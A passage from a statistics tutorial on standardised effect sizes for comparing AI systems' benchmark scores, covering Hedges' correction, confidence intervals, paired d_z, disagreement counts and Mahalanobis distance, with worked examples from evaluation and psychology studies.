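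A reader who has only published figures can at least check how much the choice of pooled variance matters. Jung and Aloe (2025) warn in *Standardized Mean Differences* that these measures are highly sensitive to each study's own SD. They propose recalculating them with a common level of variability to see whether the conclusions change.

### Small samples and Hedges' g

With few observations, d tends to overstate the true standardised gap, because underestimating the SD raises d more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If the true SD is 0.32 and the estimate is 0.10 too low, an 8-point gap gives a d of 0.36 instead of 0.25, an increase of 0.11. If the estimate is 0.10 too high, d is 0.19, a decrease of 0.06.

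Hedges' g corrects for this by shrinking d slightly. A close approximation is

g = d × [1 − 3 / (4 × (n_A + n_B) − 9)].

The correction is less than 0.1% with 400 questions for each system, 2% with 20 and 20% with three. Benchmarks rarely have so few questions, but the correction matters when each observation is a whole run or a whole model. For example, with ten runs of each system, a d of 8 becomes a g of 7.7.

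The correction removes the average error, but an estimate from three runs is still very imprecise. Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau warn that some authors use "Hedges' g" for the uncorrected figure, so a write-up should give the formula.

### A confidence interval for d

Like any estimate from a sample, d has a standard error. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal representations, uses a common large-sample formula:

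SE of d = √[(n_A + n_B) / (n_A × n_B) + d² / (2 × (n_A + n_B))].

The first term covers the uncertainty in the gap, and the second covers the uncertainty in the SD. For A and B,

SE of d = √(0.00500 + 0.00004) = 0.071.

The 95% confidence interval is 0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or about 0.11 to 0.39. So even with 400 questions for each system, the size of d is quite uncertain. If B had answered only 100 questions, the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.48.

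A useful check is to divide both limits of the interval for the raw gap, 3.6 and 12.4 points, by the pooled SD, which again gives 0.11 and 0.39. *Standardized Effect Size Estimation*, a set of teaching notes by Karl Wuensch, describes this shortcut for a single sample and says it may be adequate when the sample is large.

The large-sample formula underestimates the variance of d by about 19% with 3 to 20 observations per group, according to Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau's calculations. It is also inaccurate when both the variances and the sample sizes are very unequal. With 1,000 questions for E and 100 for F, it gives an SE of 0.11, whereas dividing the SE of their 35-point gap (4.9 points) by the pooled SD gives 0.19. The formula's SE is too small here because it assumes that F's marks are nearly as consistent as E's.

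The noncentral t method is the usual alternative for small samples. A t statistic is a gap divided by its SE. The ordinary t distribution describes how this statistic varies from sample to sample when the true gap is zero. The noncentral t distribution describes how it varies when the true gap is nonzero, and has a longer tail on the side of larger gaps.

No formula gives the limits of the interval directly (*Effect sizes of the differences between means without assuming the variance equality*, 2019), so software has to search for them. The lower limit is the true value of d at which a t statistic at least as large as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the true value at which a t statistic at least as small as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time.

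Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau prefer a different version, which takes both limits from a single noncentral distribution based on the observed d. For A and B, both versions again give 0.11 to 0.39. In their simulations, with a true d of 0.67, the simpler symmetrical interval was as good as the noncentral one once each group had more than 20 observations, but larger effects need larger samples for the symmetrical interval to do as well.

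These methods all assume that the marks follow a bell curve with the same variance for both systems, and right-or-wrong marks clearly don't follow a bell curve. The bootstrap avoids both assumptions, but it needs the individual marks:

1. Draw 400 of A's marks at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same with B's marks.
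3. Calculate d from the two new samples.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* uses 2,000 bootstrap repetitions. If the questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the analyst should resample whole groups. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, but not for complicated estimators or sampling schemes. It is a reasonable way to compute an interval for d when the variances are very unequal.

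### Recovering d from a t statistic

Some papers report a t-test but no SDs. If the test was an unpaired one with a pooled variance, the reader can recover d from the t statistic and the two sample sizes:

d = t × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B).

For A and B, multiplying t (3.53) by the square root (0.0707) gives a d of 0.25. *Standardized Effect Size Estimation* gives a real example, the school grades of 33 girls and 55 boys in Vermont. The pooled t of 3.267 gives a d of 0.72, which is also the difference in average grades divided by the pooled SD.

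The formula gives the wrong d if the t statistic came from a paired test. A and B answered the same 400 questions, and a paired test gives a t of 5.5, which the formula converts to a d of 0.39. That is more than 50% larger than the correct figure. The degrees of freedom usually show which test a paper used. A paired test on 400 questions has 399, while an unpaired test with 400 marks per system has 798.

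Welch's t-test, which many analysts now use by default, causes a different problem. It keeps the two variances separate instead of pooling them, and its degrees of freedom are usually not a whole number. Keeping the variances separate makes no difference to the recovered d when the sample sizes are equal, and very little in the Vermont example, where the SDs were 0.83 and 0.81 and Welch's t was 3.24. But with 1,000 questions for E and 100 for F, Welch's t is about 7.1, which the formula turns into a d of 0.74, while the weighted pool gives 1.37 for the same data.

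If d is recovered from a t statistic that accounts for related questions, it will be too small. On DROP, a reading test, grouping the questions by passage tripled the SE of a model's score. A similar increase in the SE of the gap would cut the recovered d to a third of its value. The sample sizes also have to match the observations used in the test. If the test compared five run averages per system, n is 5 for each system, however many questions the benchmark has, and the result is a run-level d.

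If a paper gives only an exact p-value, the reader can convert it into a t statistic and then into d. A bound such as "p < 0.001" gives only a minimum for each. With 400 questions for each system, p < 0.001 means that t is at least 3.3 and d at least 0.23, but d could be far larger.

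## Paired results, where both systems answer the same questions

When two systems answer the same questions, an analyst can subtract one system's mark from the other's on each question. If A earns 1.0 on a question and B earns 0.82, the paired difference is 0.18. The 400 paired differences between A and B have a mean of 0.08, which equals the raw gap, and their own SD. Dividing their mean by their SD gives a version of d called d_z. The earlier figure of 2.85 for two ways of marking is a d_z.

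The SD of the paired differences depends on how closely the two systems' marks move together. In the example, A's mark is 0.30 above A's mean of 0.70, and B's is 0.20 above B's mean of 0.62, so the paired difference is 0.10 above its own mean. The square of that distance is

(0.30 − 0.20)² = 0.30² + 0.20² − 2 × 0.30 × 0.20.

Averaging each of the three terms over all 400 questions gives A's variance, B's variance and twice the covariance. The covariance is the correlation, r, times the two SDs, so

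variance of the paired differences = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × r × SD of A × SD of B.

For A and B, the variance of the score differences is 0.0900 + 0.1156 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.0832. The square root is 0.288, so d_z is 0.08 / 0.288 = 0.28, slightly more than the pooled d of 0.25.

The two figures are close only because the correlation is 0.6. In the table, the correlation changes while the means and SDs of A and B stay the same.

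| Correlation | SD of the paired differences | SE of the gap, in points | d_z | Pooled d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.453 | 2.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.380 | 1.9 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.288 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.148 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

If both systems have the same SD, the variance of the paired differences simplifies to 2 × SD² × (1 − r), and

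d_z = d / √(2(1 − r)).

At a correlation of 0.5 the square root is 1, so d_z equals d. At higher correlations d_z is larger than d, and at lower ones it is smaller. d_z has no upper limit, because the paired differences can be almost constant. If B scored exactly 0.08 less than A on every question, the SD of the differences would be zero and d_z would be infinite, although the gap would still be 8 points.

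### Pairing and the standard error

Pairing can improve the estimate of how uncertain the gap is, and it can supply the denominator of d. Analysts who have the marks for each question should always use pairing to estimate the uncertainty. Whether they should also use it for the denominator depends on what they want to know.

Miller advises pairing in language-model evaluation, although the method is standard statistics. He calls the reduction in SE "free" because it needs no extra questions. He recommends that technical reports give the gap, its SE and the correlation for every pair of models they compare. With the correlation and the two SDs, a reader can calculate every version of d in this section.

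When the two systems' scores have equal SDs, pairing reduces the variance of the gap by a fraction equal to their correlation. Miller's example understates this reduction. He takes two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5, so each variance is 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24. Without pairing, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances, 1/6. Miller gives the paired variance as 1/9, a reduction of a third, but his formula subtracts twice the covariance, which gives 1/12, a reduction of half. The same error affects his estimate that a benchmark needs 969 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between these models. The corrected number is about 727.

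If the two systems' marks were negatively correlated, pairing would make the SE larger. The analyst should still pair, because the unpaired SE would be too small.

An analyst can account for the pairing in the confidence interval and still divide by the pooled SD. In the bootstrap from the last section, the analyst now draws 400 questions at random, with replacement, and keeps both marks for each question drawn, instead of drawing A's marks and B's marks separately. The middle 95% of the resulting values of d should run from about 0.16 to 0.34, compared with 0.11 to 0.39 when the analyst ignores the pairing. Dividing the limits of the paired interval for the raw gap, 5.2 and 10.8 points, by the pooled SD gives the same range.

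The same resamples also give an interval for d_z, which should run from about 0.18 to 0.38. Its centre is different because d_z is a different quantity.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose we also compare A with an earlier version of itself that has the same mean and SD as B, so A again leads by 8 points. The two versions of A tend to fail on the same questions, and their marks correlate at 0.9. The pooled d is 0.25 for both comparisons, but d_z is 0.28 against B and 0.54 against the earlier version. d_z is higher against the earlier version because A's lead over it, though no larger on average, varies less from question to question.

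Daniël Lakens gives a psychology example of the same problem in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*. Two films get ten ratings each, with means of 8.7 and 7.7 out of 10 and SDs of 0.82 and 0.95. If twenty different people gave the ratings, d is 1.13. If the same ten people rated both films, the correlation between their two sets of ratings is 0.73 and d_z is 1.50. For a 95% chance of a significant result, a repeat study needs 44 people if each person sees one film, but 8 if everyone sees both.

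Researchers disagree about which number describes the size of the effect. Some want a figure they can compare across studies with different designs. Lakens cites Dunlap and colleagues, who argue that the correlation between paired scores makes an effect easier to detect but no larger, and that d_z therefore overestimates it. Other researchers consider differences between individuals irrelevant to the hypothesis and prefer an effect size that excludes them, as the paired test does.

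For benchmarks, Dunlap's argument is usually more convincing. Someone choosing between A and B wants to know how far apart they are, and that shouldn't depend on whether the same questions are hard for both systems. But d_z is a reasonable summary when consistency matters. For example, a developer who has changed a prompt may want to know whether the change helps on nearly every question or helps a lot on some and hurts on others. The guide to the R package effectsize also describes d_z in terms of consistency, noting that a small but stable difference will have a large d_z.

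There are two other common versions of d for paired data, and both try to stay close to the unpaired value.

| Version | Denominator | A and B, r = 0.6 | Same means and SDs, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled d | Square root of the pooled variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| d_av | Average of the two SDs | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| d_rm | SD of the paired differences, divided by √(2(1 − r)) | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| d_z | SD of the paired differences | 0.28 | 0.54 |

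The average-SD version, d_av, ignores the correlation. Lakens generally recommends it for research that others will combine with unpaired studies. On a benchmark, there is little reason to switch to it from the pooled d because the two are nearly the same.

The repeated-measures version, d_rm, multiplies d_z by √(2(1 − r)) to remove the effect of the correlation. This is convenient when a paper reports only a paired t-test and a correlation. d_rm equals the pooled d when the SDs are equal and is smaller when they differ, by an amount that grows as the correlation rises. If the correlation between A and B were 0.99, d_rm would be only 0.19. Lakens warns that d_rm can be unreasonably conservative when the correlation is high.

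Lakens recommends d_z for planning a study because it determines how much data a paired test requires. An evaluator would need about 100 questions (7.85 / 0.28²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between A and B. If the correlation were 0.9, about 27 would be enough.

Readers can also easily calculate d_z from a published paired t-test by dividing the t statistic by the square root of the number of questions. For A and B, that is 5.5 / 20 = 0.28. Converting d_z into a pooled d requires the correlation or the two SDs, and many papers report neither. A paper that reports d for paired results should therefore specify which version it uses. A sensible default is to report the pooled d with a paired confidence interval and the correlation.

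### Right-or-wrong marks

If every answer is either right or wrong, a paired difference can only be 1, 0 or −1. It is 0 whenever both systems are right or both are wrong, so d_z depends only on the number of questions and on how the systems disagree. Let b be the number of questions that only the first system gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the total. Then

gap = (b − c) / n

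variance of the paired differences = (b + c) / n − gap².

Suppose system H gets 296 of 400 questions right and system J gets 264, a gap of 8 percentage points. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only H right | 60 | 34 |
| Only J right | 28 | 2 |
| Both right | 236 | 262 |
| Both wrong | 76 | 102 |
| Correlation | 0.49 | 0.80 |
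| SD of the paired differences | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| d_z | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The pooled d is 0.18 in both columns, and in both a company that replaced J with H would get 32 more right answers. In the first column, however, H would fail on 28 questions that J got right, and in the second on only two. This difference might matter a great deal if the company had built other software that relies on J's right answers. The two disagreement counts show it more clearly than d_z does, and they take up no more room in a report.

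A reader can't work out the counts from the two percentages, but the gap sets a ceiling on d_z. For a given gap, d_z is largest when the systems disagree on the fewest questions, which happens when J never succeeds where H fails. It then equals √(gap / (1 − gap)). For an 8-point gap (0.08), the ceiling is 0.29. A d_z of 1 would require a gap of at least 50 points.

Results on real benchmarks usually resemble the first column. Wang compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired differences is usually close to the variance of one model's marks. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5, so d_z and the pooled d are nearly equal. At a score of 70%, it also implies about 84 disagreements in 400 questions, close to the 88 in the first column. A pattern of 34 against 2 is more likely between two versions of the same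 model.

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) gives disagreement counts for several changes to systems that answer questions about long videos. These systems process only a few frames of each video. One change selected the frames with a multi-step method instead of spacing them evenly. Another added an automatic transcript of the soundtrack after the question. The values of d_z here follow from Lin's counts.

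| Change | Right only with the change | Right only without it | Questions | Gap, in points | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected frames, Video-MME | 22 | 15 | 200 | +3.5 | 0.08 |
| Selected frames, Video-MME, different model | 73 | 79 | 900 | −0.7 | −0.02 |
| Added transcript, XD-Violence | 2 | 22 | 200 | −10 | −0.30 |
| Added transcript, UCF-Crime | 1 | 27 | 200 | −13 | −0.37 |

Lin tested these gaps with McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements and gives the chance that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. Selecting frames changed the result on 37 of the 200 questions, split 22 to 15, and a fair coin would often give a split at least that uneven. The transcript changed only 24 results on XD-Violence, but 22 of them were for the worse, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries.

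The 3.5-point gain from selecting frames turned out to be mostly luck. When Lin ran the same comparison on all 900 questions, the gain fell to 1.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Lin also drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full results, and in 35.8% of them selecting frames appeared to lower the score. Pairing makes an estimate more precise, but the estimate is still unreliable when the two systems disagree on very few questions.

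### Repeated runs raise d_z more than d

Averaging several runs increases d_z more than it increases d, because it also raises the correlation. C's luck on one attempt at a question is independent of D's luck on the same question, so this randomness adds to both variances but not to the covariance, which comes only from lasting differences in difficulty.

C and D each have a between-question variance of 0.10 and a within-question variance of 0.11. Suppose the correlation between their long-run average marks is 0.8, so the covariance is 0.08.

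| Runs per question | Correlation between question averages | Pooled d | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Going from one run to an unlimited number raises d by 45% and d_z by about 150%. Even if exactly the same questions were difficult for C and D, the correlation between their marks on a single run would be at most 0.10 / 0.21, or 0.48. That is below the crossover, so d_z would still be slightly smaller than d.

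Wang's results suggest that increases of this size are common. On MATH500, the choice of questions typically contributes less than half as much to the SE of the gap as the randomness of the answers does. Removing all the randomness would therefore more than double d_z. On HumanEval, averaging as well as pairing lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

Wang also compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. With one answer per problem, the gap was 1.7 times its paired SE. After he averaged the marks over five consecutive saved versions of each model, the gap was 3.5 times its SE. Dividing these by the square root of 500 gives a d_z of 0.08 before averaging and 0.16 after. A reader who saw only the two d_z values might wrongly think the second came from a better training method.

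### A study where d_z was smaller than d

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) reported both figures for the same data in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They used simulated patients to train a copy of Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct a patient's first psychiatric interview, then compared it with the original on 60 scenarios. In each scenario, one psychiatrist played the same patient twice, once with each model, in written conversations at least 48 hours apart. Psychiatrists from a separate panel of 15 graded the transcripts on 18 clinical skills, each from 1 to 5.

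The trained model averaged 3.04 and the original 2.32. The mean paired difference, calculated from the unrounded means, was 0.73, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.96. The standardised difference was 0.77 as d_z and 0.97 as ordinary d.

Dividing 0.73 by each figure gives an SD of about 0.95 for the paired differences and about 0.75 for the scores themselves. If the two models' scores had similar SDs, the correlation between them was only about 0.2, so a transcript's score was a poor predictor of its partner's, even though their scenarios matched.

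Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the grading. No psychiatrist graded both transcripts from the same scenario, so a strict grader might have marked one and a lenient grader the other. If the same person had graded both, much of the effect of their strictness would have cancelled out in the subtraction. This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the two conversations were also very different. The trained model typically took 60 turns and the original took 8. With one grader per transcript, the study can't separate the graders' disagreements from real differences between the conversations.

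Their explanation also fits the higher d_z of 1.48 when a single language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded all the transcripts, compared with 0.71 for the psychiatrists on a combined score of 22 items. A single grader probably applied a steadier standard to each pair, but it also used a different marking scheme, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a single grader. When simulated patients replaced the psychiatrists playing patients, d_z rose again, to 2.11, because the gap between the systems grew from 0.21 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the SD of the paired differences rose only from about 0.14 to 0.16.

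Pairing still made the main estimate more precise. An unpaired analysis of the psychiatrists' grades would have given an interval from about 0.46 to 1.00, slightly wider than the paired one. Any positive correlation narrows the interval, but only a correlation above about 0.5 makes d_z larger than d.

The denominator of d_z can differ between skills within one study, so equal gains can give different effect sizes. The trained model gained 0.81 points both on taking a medication history and on gathering information. The d_z was 0.53 for the medication history, where the paired differences had an SD of about 1.5 points, and 0.72 for gathering information, where the SD was about 1.1 points.

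## Mahalanobis distance with one score and with several

A study that grades two systems on several skills, like the one on psychiatric interviews, produces a standardised difference for each skill. Mahalanobis distance (D) combines these differences into one number that accounts for how much each score varies and how strongly the scores correlate.

### The general formula

For systems A and B,

D = √[(m_A − m_B)ᵀ S⁻¹ (m_A − m_B)].

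Here m_A is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) containing A's mean on each score, and m_B contains B's. Subtracting one from the other gives a list of raw gaps. The raised T turns the first copy of this list from a column into a row, so that the multiplication produces a single number.

S is the pooled covariance matrix, a square table with one row and one column for each score. The variance of each score is on the diagonal, and the covariances between different scores fill the other cells. Every entry averages the two systems' own figures, with the same weights as the pooled variance. (Earlier sections used the covariance between two systems' marks on the same question. The covariances in S are between two different scores of the same system, such as the accuracy and the clarity of its answers.)

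S⁻¹, the inverse of S, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by S. The inverse of an ordinary number is 1 divided by that number, so multiplying by S⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing by a variance.

The psychologist Del Giudice (2017), in *Heterogeneity Coefficients for Mahalanobis’ D as a Multivariate Effect Size*, gives an equivalent formula that is often more convenient:

D = √(dᵀ R⁻¹ d),

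where d is the list of standardised differences and R is the table of correlations between the scores. With this version, a reader can calculate D from a paper that reports only the d values and the correlations.

### The reduction to one score

If A and B have only one score each, the list of gaps contains one number and so does the covariance matrix. The calculation is then ordinary arithmetic:

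1. The gap is 0.08.
2. S is the pooled variance, 0.1028, and its inverse is 1 / 0.1028 = 9.73.
3. D squared is 0.08 × 9.73 × 0.08 = 0.062.
4. D is the square root of 0.062, or 0.25.

With one score, D = √(gap² / pooled variance), which is the size of the gap divided by the pooled SD, or the absolute value of Cohen's d. *Mahalanobis' D (a multivariate Cohen's d)*, the R Documentation page for the function in the effectsize package, says that the formula reduces to Cohen's d with one variable, which is true except that D drops the sign.

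For paired results, the formula uses the mean paired difference on each score and the covariance matrix of those differences. With one score, it gives the absolute value of d_z, which for A and B is √(0.08² / 0.0832) = 0.28. To compute the paired version in effectsize, the analyst enters a single table of paired differences instead of two tables of marks.

### Hotelling's T squared

Hotelling's T squared extends the t-test to several scores at once. It tests whether chance alone could explain all the gaps together. D measures the size of the same gaps, so T squared is related to D as t is to d:

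T² = D² × (n_A × n_B) / (n_A + n_B) for unpaired results

T² = D² × n for paired results, with D calculated from the paired differences.

For A and B, the unpaired T squared is 0.0623 × 200 = 12.5. Its square root, 3.53, is the unpaired t statistic. The paired T squared is 0.0769 × 400 = 30.8, and its square root, 5.5, is the paired t statistic. Like t, T squared grows with the number of questions.

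### The missing sign

D can be 0.25 whether A leads B or B leads A, so anyone who reports it also needs to say which system has the higher mean.

The missing sign causes more trouble when someone averages results. If A leads by a d of 0.25 on one benchmark and trails by 0.25 on another, the average d is 0 but the average D is 0.25. A reader who saw only the average D might think one system was consistently ahead.

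If A and B had answered separate sets of 50 questions, the confidence interval for d would run from about −0.14 to 0.64, which allows for either system being better. D can't be negative, so its interval would start at zero. A bootstrap interval for D usually won't include zero even if the systems are identical, because nearly every resample contains some difference, so it can't replace a significance test. By default, the effectsize function gives a one-sided interval with only a lower limit, and the analyst has to request a two-sided one.

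### D and D squared

R's built-in mahalanobis function and MATLAB's mahal return D squared, while effectsize and the Python library SciPy return D. For A and B, D squared is 0.062, and a reader who mistook it for D would think the gap was a quarter of its real size. When D is above 1, the same mistake makes the gap look larger than it is, so a D of 3 would be read as 9. The usual labels for small and large values of d don't apply to D squared.

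Another mistake is possible in SciPy, because its function takes the inverse of the covariance matrix. Entering the pooled variance of 0.1028 instead of its inverse gives a distance of 0.026 for A and B. The easiest way to catch either mistake is to run the function on one score first and check that the result matches d.

### Why D tends to be too high

Suppose two equally good systems each answer a different set of 50 questions. Over many such comparisons, d averages zero, because chance makes it positive about as often as negative. D averages about 0.16, because it is positive whichever system scores higher. With 400 questions per system, D still averages about 0.06.

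Del Giudice, in *Measuring Sex Differences and Similarities*, gives a correction:

corrected D = √[D² × (N − k − 3) / (N − 2) − k × N / (n_A × n_B)],

where N is the total number of observations and k is the number of scores. If the part under the square root is negative, the corrected D is zero. For an observed D of 0.25 on one score:

| Questions per system | First term | Second term | Corrected D |
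|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0621 | 0.0050 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.0610 | 0.0400 | 0.14 |
| 33 | 0.0603 | 0.0606 | 0 |

This correction is larger than one score requires. If the true distance were 0.25, the observed D with 50 questions per system would average about 0.27, a bias of 0.02, but the correction removes 0.10. It removes too much because the formula makes D squared right on average (apart from the rounding up to zero), and taking the square root of an unbiased figure introduces a new bias. The formula also assumes that the systems answered separate questions. A and B answered the same 400 questions, so the second term should be about 0.002 and the corrected D about 0.245.

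With one score, it is simpler to keep the signed d and apply Hedges' correction, which leaves d at 0.25 with either 400 or 50 questions.

The correction matters much more with several scores, because the chance differences on all of them add up. Two identical systems with 50 questions each and 15 scores per answer would typically have a measured D of about 0.8. Del Giudice's rule of thumb is to have at least 100 observations per score across both systems, which keeps the bias below 0.05 if D is at least 0.45. He warns that the bias can still be substantial for smaller distances. Most gaps between competing AI systems are in that smaller range.

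### Two benchmarks

D becomes useful in its own right when there are at least two scores. Suppose A and B write programs for the same 400 tasks, and two benchmarks mark the programs, one for whether they work and the other for how readable they are. Within each system, the two marks correlate at 0.5. With two scores, the formula becomes

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2 × r × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − r²).

If A leads by a d of 0.25 on both benchmarks, D squared is (0.0625 + 0.0625 − 0.0625) / 0.75 = 0.083, and D is 0.29. If A leads by 0.25 on one and trails by the same amount on the other, D squared is (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) / 0.75 = 0.25, and D is 0.50.

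The second result is larger because the positive correlation means that programs that work also tend to be readable. A system whose programs work better but are harder to read goes against this pattern, so its results are easier to tell apart from the other system's.

Suppose we divide each mark by its SD and then add the two marks for each program. The SD of the totals is √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.73, and a system that leads by 0.25 on both marks leads by 0.5 on the total, which is 0.29 SDs. If we subtract one mark from the other instead, the SD is √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 1. A system that leads by 0.25 on one mark and trails by 0.25 on the other then differs from the other system by 0.5 SDs. D is the difference, in SDs, on the weighted combination of scores that puts the two systems furthest apart, so it can never be smaller than the largest single d, ignoring signs.

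| Values of d on the two benchmarks | D if r = 0 | D if r = 0.5 | D if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 0.25 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 and −0.25 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.12 |

At a correlation of 0.5, leading on both benchmarks gives the same D as leading on one and tying on the other. At 0.9, leading on both gives the smallest D of the three. A larger D means that the two systems' results are easier to tell apart, which can happen when neither system is better overall. A company choosing between A and B would learn more from the two values of d than from D.

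*Understanding the Magnitude of Psychological Differences Between Women and Men* (Eagly and Revelle, 2022) gives a real example with gaps in opposite directions. In an Austrian survey, 576 people rated how typical everyday behaviours were of them. Men scored higher on a scale of typically male behaviours (d = 1.24), and women scored higher on a scale of typically female ones (d = −1.82). The Mahalanobis distance (D) for the two scales together was 2.90.

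The two scales correlated at 0.45 among people of the same sex but at −0.08 in the whole sample, where the gaps between men and women hid the relationship. Using −0.08 in the formula would give a D of about 2.1. An evaluator makes the same mistake by pooling two systems' marks before calculating the correlation.

D is also hard to use across two ordinary benchmarks. It depends on the correlation between their scores, which requires observations that have both scores. The benchmarks have different questions, so no question has both. The evaluator could use whole runs as the observations, but D would then be a run-level distance. D is easier to use when one benchmark marks each answer on several criteria.

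### The distance from one point to a population

The same formula can measure how far a single point is from the mean of a population. With one score, this distance is the number of SDs between the observation and the mean. For example, a mark of 0.10 is 2 SDs below A's mean, so its distance is 2. By the definition of the variance, the average squared distance of A's marks from their mean is 1. A distance of 1 is therefore unremarkable for a single mark, but it would be very large between two systems' means.

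Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used the point-to-population version. They gave six openly available language models a Norwegian questionnaire that scores people from 6 to 36 on each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They compared each model's five scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians. They calculated the covariance matrix from the human scores alone, because each model supplied only one set of scores. They describe the result as the distance of a single point from the centre of the human distribution. They report the squared distance as d², which a reader could mistake for the square of Cohen's d.

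Three of the models passed an attention check. The researchers also tested them with a persona, a short instruction to answer as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent.

| Model | D squared | D | D squared with persona | D with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.65 | 1.91 | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.26 | 2.50 | 2.37 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.59 | 3.40 | 2.69 | 1.64 |

The paper reports that the persona brought the models 44 to 77% closer to the Norwegian mean, measured by D squared. Measured by D, the reduction is 25 to 52%. Both ranges are correct, but using D squared makes the effect seem considerably larger.

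Gemma 4's scores illustrate the effect of the correlations. It scored about 6 points above the Norwegian mean on both care and fairness, or roughly 1.5 SDs on each. If these two scores were uncorrelated, they would on their own give a squared distance of 5.0. The squared distance is only 3.1 because Norwegians who score high on one often score high on the other (r = 0.61).

A lower distance is not always more human-like, although Andersen and Dichas treat it that way. Across the 1,282 respondents, the average squared distance from their own mean is about 5, because each of the five scores contributes 1 on average. Gemma 4, at 3.65, was therefore closer to the mean than the average Norwegian was, even without the persona. A model that gave exactly the mean answers would have a distance of zero, which hardly any person would have.

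The three models that failed the attention check also had scores near the human mean. One gave nearly the same answer to most questions regardless of content. Andersen and Dichas warn against treating such scores as evidence that a model is human-like, and they exclude the three models from their main analysis.

Reversing the order of the answer scale also cut Gemma 4's squared distance from 5.42 to 2.80 and Qwen3-14B's from 8.98 to 4.42. The table's figures for these two models are based on scores averaged over both orders. Those for Qwen3-8B are based on the normal order only, because it failed the attention check with the scale reversed.

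These figures measure how far each model is from humans, not how far apart two models are. With one score, a model 1 SD above the human mean and another 1 SD below it both have a distance of 1, although they are 2 SDs apart. Gemma 4 differed from Norwegians mainly on care and fairness, while Qwen3-14B also differed on purity. Subtracting one model's distance from the other's would not show this difference.

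### The dispute over D with many variables

The best-known argument about D concerns personality differences between men and women. In *The Distance Between Mars and Venus*, Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing (2012) analysed the answers of 10,261 Americans to a questionnaire covering 15 personality traits. The average d for a single trait was 0.44, ignoring signs, but D for all 15 traits together was 2.71. If the scores follow a bell curve, the distributions for men and women share 10% of their combined area. Irwing told a journalist that men and women were psychologically "almost a different species".

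Their argument for D is that averaging the separate differences underestimates the total. They use the analogy of two towns. If one town is 3 miles north, 3 miles east and 3,000 feet higher than the other, the three differences average 2.2 miles, but the towns are 4.3 miles apart.

Critics object that D grows with the number of variables. *Controversy about average personality differences between men and women* (Gelman, 2012) quotes a reply from the psychologist Janet Hyde. She says that D uses the combination of scores that maximises the difference between groups, so a large enough set of personality measures will produce a fairly large difference. Gelman, a statistician, calculates that if two groups differ by 0.2 on each of 30 uncorrelated measures, D is 0.2 × √30 = 1.1.

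This growth depends heavily on the correlations, which Gelman leaves out for simplicity. If every pair of the 30 measures correlated at 0.5 and all the gaps went in the same direction, D would be only 0.28. If half the gaps went the other way, it would be 1.5. Eagly and Revelle defend D by pointing out that a new variable can't increase it if it only repeats information from the others. But a new variable can't decrease it either, so anyone who wants a larger D can keep adding variables.

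Del Giudice accepts that D is meaningful only for a coherent set of variables with a theoretical justification. Personality traits arguably meet this condition, but a collection of AI benchmarks often doesn't, because its contents depend on which tests are available. Two evaluators could get very different values of D for the same pair of systems by choosing different benchmarks.

D also doesn't show how much each variable contributes to it. In the personality study, removing just one trait, sensitivity, reduced D from 2.71 to 1.71. Del Giudice later proposed a coefficient that runs from 0, when every variable contributes equally, to 1, when one variable accounts for all of D. The coefficient was 0.95 for the personality study, and still 0.80 without sensitivity. This means the differences are concentrated in a few traits, though Del Giudice argues that it doesn't invalidate the 2.71.

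D also depended on how the researchers handled measurement error. Del Giudice reports that the raw questionnaire scores gave a D of 1.49. A standard correction for unreliable measurement raised it to 1.72, and a statistical model of the underlying traits raised it to 2.71. The highest figure therefore describes estimated traits, which overlap a good deal less than the scores people received.

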